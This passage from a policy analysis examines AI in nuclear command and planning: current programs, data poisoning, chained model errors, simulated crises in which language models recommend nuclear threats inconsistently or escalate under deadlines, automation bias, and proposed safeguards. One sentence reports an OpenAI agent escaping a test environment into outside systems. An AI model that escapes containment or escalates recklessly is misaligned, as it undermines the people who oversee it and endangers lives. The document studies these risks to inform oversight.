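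Those are hopes, and there is less evidence about actual programs. The table is based on interviews with Correll in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans 'faster and sooner' with AI* (2026) and with the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks (2026), as well as Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) and The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*.

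| Use of AI | What the public knew by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Routing and managing aircraft and other assets | In use at Strategic Command |
| Protecting NC3 networks from cyberattack | Work under way |
| Removing false missile tracks from warning data | Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force in 2024 |
| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data to find threats | The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had announced plans |
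| Comparing a launch's heat with that of past launches, or spotting a faulty sensor | Proposed |
| Simplifying command and control, and modeling nuclear planning | Contractors were hiring people for the work |
| Choosing targets or weapons for the nuclear war plan | No public evidence |

DefenseScoop's headline refers to war plans, but the examples in the article concern moving and supplying forces. On nuclear weapons, Correll said only that the command would be "very deliberate" about technology and keep a "human-in-the-loop for decision-making". The job advertisements that The New Republic found are also weak evidence. Lockheed Martin, for example, advertised for an AI research engineer at the command's headquarters in Nebraska. Such advertisements show what a company hopes to build, which the command may never accept.

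Experts disagree about how quickly militaries are adding AI to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI into nuclear command and control. Three months earlier, Scharre and Depp had said nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. They probably disagree partly about what counts as AI in NC3. A program that looks for intruders on a nuclear communications network counts, but it does not help judge whether missiles are coming.

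### The rest of the military

Other parts of the armed forces have moved much faster. During the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify potential targets, which greatly shortened the work, Agahi reports. Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment, expanded its use of AI-assisted displays during the same war, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Army has tried COA-GPT, a program that generates and compares plans, at a large exercise in California, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth gave the Pentagon's AI office authority to make more data available to such programs, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

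A program's success at routing cargo aircraft is poor evidence that it can judge a missile warning. But transport programs can still affect nuclear planning. General Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command, told DefenseScoop that AI lets his staff give Correll options sooner, so that Correll can develop his own plans faster. If a program in Reed's command overestimated how many tanker aircraft would be free, planners in Omaha might use that estimate to plan bomber missions without knowing that a program had produced it.

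Target data can contain errors in the same way. On February 28, 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. A nuclear planner who used a wrong entry from a target list could hit a school even after placing the aimpoint perfectly.

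The New Republic's greatest concern is programs that predict missile launches, because they might encourage a president to attack the missiles first. One such company, Rhombus Power, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were accurate. This rate is weak evidence of how well the company could warn of a nuclear war, because it mixes easy predictions with hard ones. A program that had predicted "no nuclear attack" every day since 1946 would have been right every time. However, Rhombus officials say the company helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not a nuclear escalation.

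Foreign programs could matter as much as American ones. Shanahan warns that AI able to find submarines at sea would weaken a country's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. If another country had such AI, an American president would have less reason to wait before responding to a doubtful warning.

### What is different for a checker

Programmers wrote every rule in the Cold War planning software, so a reviewer with the same inputs could repeat the damage calculation and get the same answer.

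In machine learning, the method behind most current AI, developers give a program many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns this way to continue text, and developers then train it further to answer questions. General Power's figure for losses over unknown defenses may have been a guess, but an officer could find it and argue with it, whereas a trained model may contain an equally doubtful assumption that nobody can locate.

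The model can give reasons for its answer, which may help a reviewer notice a false premise. But the model also generates these reasons, and they may not be what produced the answer. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) designed a simulated crisis partly to find out whether a model's stated reasons shape its choices or "merely accompany them".

A checker therefore has to judge a learned model mainly by testing it on many cases. This should work fairly well for Northrop Grumman's software, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is a missile, because countries launch missiles and rockets often enough to provide examples. But there are no examples of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to rely on single launches and simulations. The false attack of November 1979 was itself a simulation, and software that examined only how the objects moved might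 have classified it as real.

Even a correct report that missiles have been launched may not show whether they are a threat. The four missiles the Soviet Union launched in March 1980 were real, but their crews were training. Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a threat requires an understanding of politics and military context that an AI program may lack.

Errors can also spread across tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planning program makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 1,000 options. A separate program that catches nine out of ten mistakes would let one through. If both programs use the same language model, and the second repeats the first one's error half the time and catches nine out of ten of the rest, between five and six mistakes would get through. Reviewers would then see the two programs agree because of a shared error, as the command posts' screens did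 in June 1980.

An enemy might cause such errors on purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns of data poisoning, which means corrupting the information a model learns from. Shanahan also worries that small errors could grow as they pass from one AI system to the next, especially if the people at the end of the chain do not know AI was involved.

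A program could also produce more options than people can review carefully. In 1994 Strategic Command expected to have nine people reviewing the quality of its plans. In an eight-hour day, they could spend about 43 minutes on each of 100 options, but only about four minutes on each of 1,000. The command could ask the program to pick the best ten, but then nobody would look at the other 990, which might include the small option a president wanted.

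### Language models in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, is the largest test of how language models answer nuclear questions. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some scenarios. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

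In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Google's Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also recommended a nuclear attack most often, in 1.9 percent.

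These percentages can't show that a model was wrong, because the scenarios had no correct answers. The models often gave different answers to the same prompt, which is a better reason for concern. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed for 67 percent.

If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks it once has an 80 percent chance of missing that advice. If five officers each ask once, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will see it, and that officer may report it as the computer's answer.

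Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, but the models may also have learned them from how people write about North Korea. A planner who used a language model to play the enemy in a war game would need to know which explanation applies. Three models also chose nuclear options more often when the prompt said the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

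The test differed greatly from staff work in Omaha, where planners can ask follow-up questions, reject all the choices and consult classified intelligence. Jensen and colleagues used multiple choice so that they could change one thing at a time, and they did not intend it as a model of how officials should use AI. Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios and judged all of those valid, but that does not show that the answers were sound.

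Payne, at King's College London, had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play national leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the player affected that the change was an accident.

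Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

The effect of deadlines was perhaps the most useful finding for anyone checking these models. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won three-quarters of those with a time limit. Payne describes one model that seemed passive when it had time but would use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. A tester who tried only crises without deadlines would have approved that model, and an officer might then have used it with only minutes to decide.

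AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that studies like Payne's are hypothetical, because no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch. This is a good reason not to treat Payne's games as a forecast. The games also had no staff, advisers or allies, and 21 games are too few to measure how often a rare event happens. But officers could consult the same models for advice, and a tendency to rule out concessions would affect that advice.

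Neither experiment compared the models with officers in the same position, so neither shows that AI would be worse than people. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, using a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, a difference few officers would think to check for.

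### How far people defer to a machine

Unstable models are more worrying because officers cannot be relied on to reject bad advice. People often trust automated systems too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people either miss a problem because the system did not flag it or follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

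The report describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. The task was routine and no lives were at stake, so the size of the effect may not be the same in a command post. The finding about effort is more likely to apply there, because a tired officer with six minutes to decide has a strong reason to accept an answer already on the screen.

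Soldiers may handle AI better than the general public does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the Army's academy, with members of the public and found the military group less prone to automation bias and better at judging how far to trust AI. The paper credits training in decision-making and in AI, and describes its findings as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. An experiment at an academy can test how people tend to think, but it cannot reproduce the fear and noise of a real alarm. Lower automation bias among soldiers also would not protect a command whose senior leaders buy a flawed system and order everyone to use it.

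The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people behave with it later. Software that removed most of the ambiguous signals that lead warning officers to hold routine conferences would save time, and officers might rightly find the remaining alarms more believable. They would also have far less practice in dismissing false ones.

Some leaders might want less human control, because a threat is more frightening if nobody can call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, gave survey respondents different versions of a Russian threat meant to keep NATO from helping Estonia. Their three studies found some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or effective, though the results were inconsistent. Survey responses to an imaginary threat are a poor guide to how a government would react, but the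 studies identify a reason a leader might break a promise to keep people in control.

### What AI could add to a review

The best argument for using AI in nuclear planning is that people have checked plans badly without it. Civilians reviewed summaries, and presidents waited years for options for limited strikes. A program could compare every aimpoint with the president's limits overnight, list those close to cities and flag that the chairman's annex was older than the guidance it was supposed to carry out.

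A person could then confirm each problem on a map or in the documents. A false alarm from such a program would waste an hour. If the program missed a problem, the reviewers would be no worse off than before, as long as they kept checking the plan themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also describes benefits in maintenance and in keeping weapons safe and secure. In warning, AI might give leaders more time by processing satellite and radar data faster, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*.

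The case against using AI in planning is that whoever prepares the options influences the decision. Kimball fears that algorithms will give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. Shanahan thinks AI may create "false confidence" in the information leaders use. A president who picks from a list of three strikes has formally made the decision, even if a program removed the option of waiting before anyone saw the list.

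Human planners had the same power for decades, so AI did not create this problem. But Franklin Miller could demand to know how many weapons the planners had aimed at Moscow, and someone eventually had to answer. With a learned model, the people who run it may not know why it dropped an option.

These arguments support different rules for different uses of AI. AI that looks for mistakes in a finished plan is worth trying now, because people can check what it finds. AI that writes new options during a crisis needs much stronger evidence that it works, and AI that summarizes a warning needs the strongest, because people may not have time to look at the original data.

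### Testing the proposed rules against past failures

Several groups want to turn the promise of human control into working rules. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for agreements that would turn that promise into "operational safeguards", and the association published a companion article on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations. The association is also working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and a European research group on a list of specific measures, which the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes. A firebreak here is a barrier that stops an AI program from reaching data or functions outside its job.

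The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* supports firebreaks by citing a recent case in which an OpenAI agent, a program that can act on its own, escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. The paper acknowledges that this does not show that an agent could get into nuclear command systems. It also calls for measures that give leaders more time, such as taking weapons off high alert.

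Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants teams to test the systems by attacking them. Kimball proposes regular reports and independent audits, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes a formal risk assessment. Another article in War on the Rocks warns against adding AI without backups. The New Republic reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has introduced a bill that would require a person in the loop for AI targeting and control systems.

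History offers a test for each of these.

| Proposed rule | A past failure | Would the rule have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose any use of generative AI | Estimates of how hard Soviet targets were changed, usually without any Soviet work on them | Partly; readers would have known where a new figure came from, but still had to judge it |
| Firebreaks between systems | Test data entered the live warning system in November 1979 | Yes, if equipment enforced the separation; a promise to follow procedures failed within four months |
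| A backup that does not share the same AI | One faulty computer misled two command posts in June 1980 | Yes; direct data from the sensors exposed the error |
| Risk assessment before use | A company study called matching false alarms "infinitesimal" | Only if the assessors looked for causes the alarms could share |
| Independent audits | GAO audited the planning process twice without seeing the plan | Only with access to the data |
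| Teams that attack the system in tests | Power rejected the Navy's simulation and stopped his own staff's war games | Only if the commander under test could not cancel them |
| More time to decide | Planners added a launch-under-attack option in 1979, during a run of false alarms | Yes, though missiles that waited would be easier to destroy |
| A person in the loop | Cold War planners built no true way to spare cities | No; people wrote and approved the plan |

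The last row shows why a promise of human involvement needs more detail. As a start, a certificate could name the officer who approves a program's output and the evidence that officer sees. A testable rule would also set a minimum time for reviewing the evidence and limit the number of new options to what the reviewers can read. If the officer had less time than the rule requires, the staff would have to offer the president an option prepared in advance or advise waiting.

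Some of the tests could come from the experiments. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, changing the order of the answers and varying the countries. Strategic Command could require planners to do this before using a language model's advice, and to show reviewers every different answer the model gave. Payne's results suggest testing each model with and without a deadline.

The command could also measure automation bias among its own officers. In a drill, trainers would make the program give a wrong answer and record whether anyone noticed. If officers accepted 30 of 100 wrong answers, human review would have caught only 70 percent of the errors under those conditions. Trainers would have to keep these drills well away from the live warning system, because in November 1979 data from an exercise scenario entered NORAD's live system and appeared as a Soviet missile attack.

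Rules between countries are at a much earlier stage. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a communication channel for incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Neither has a means of enforcement or verification. The channel could still help if a faulty program put American forces on alert and Chinese officers saw them moving, but American officials could explain the mistake only after their own officers had recognized it.
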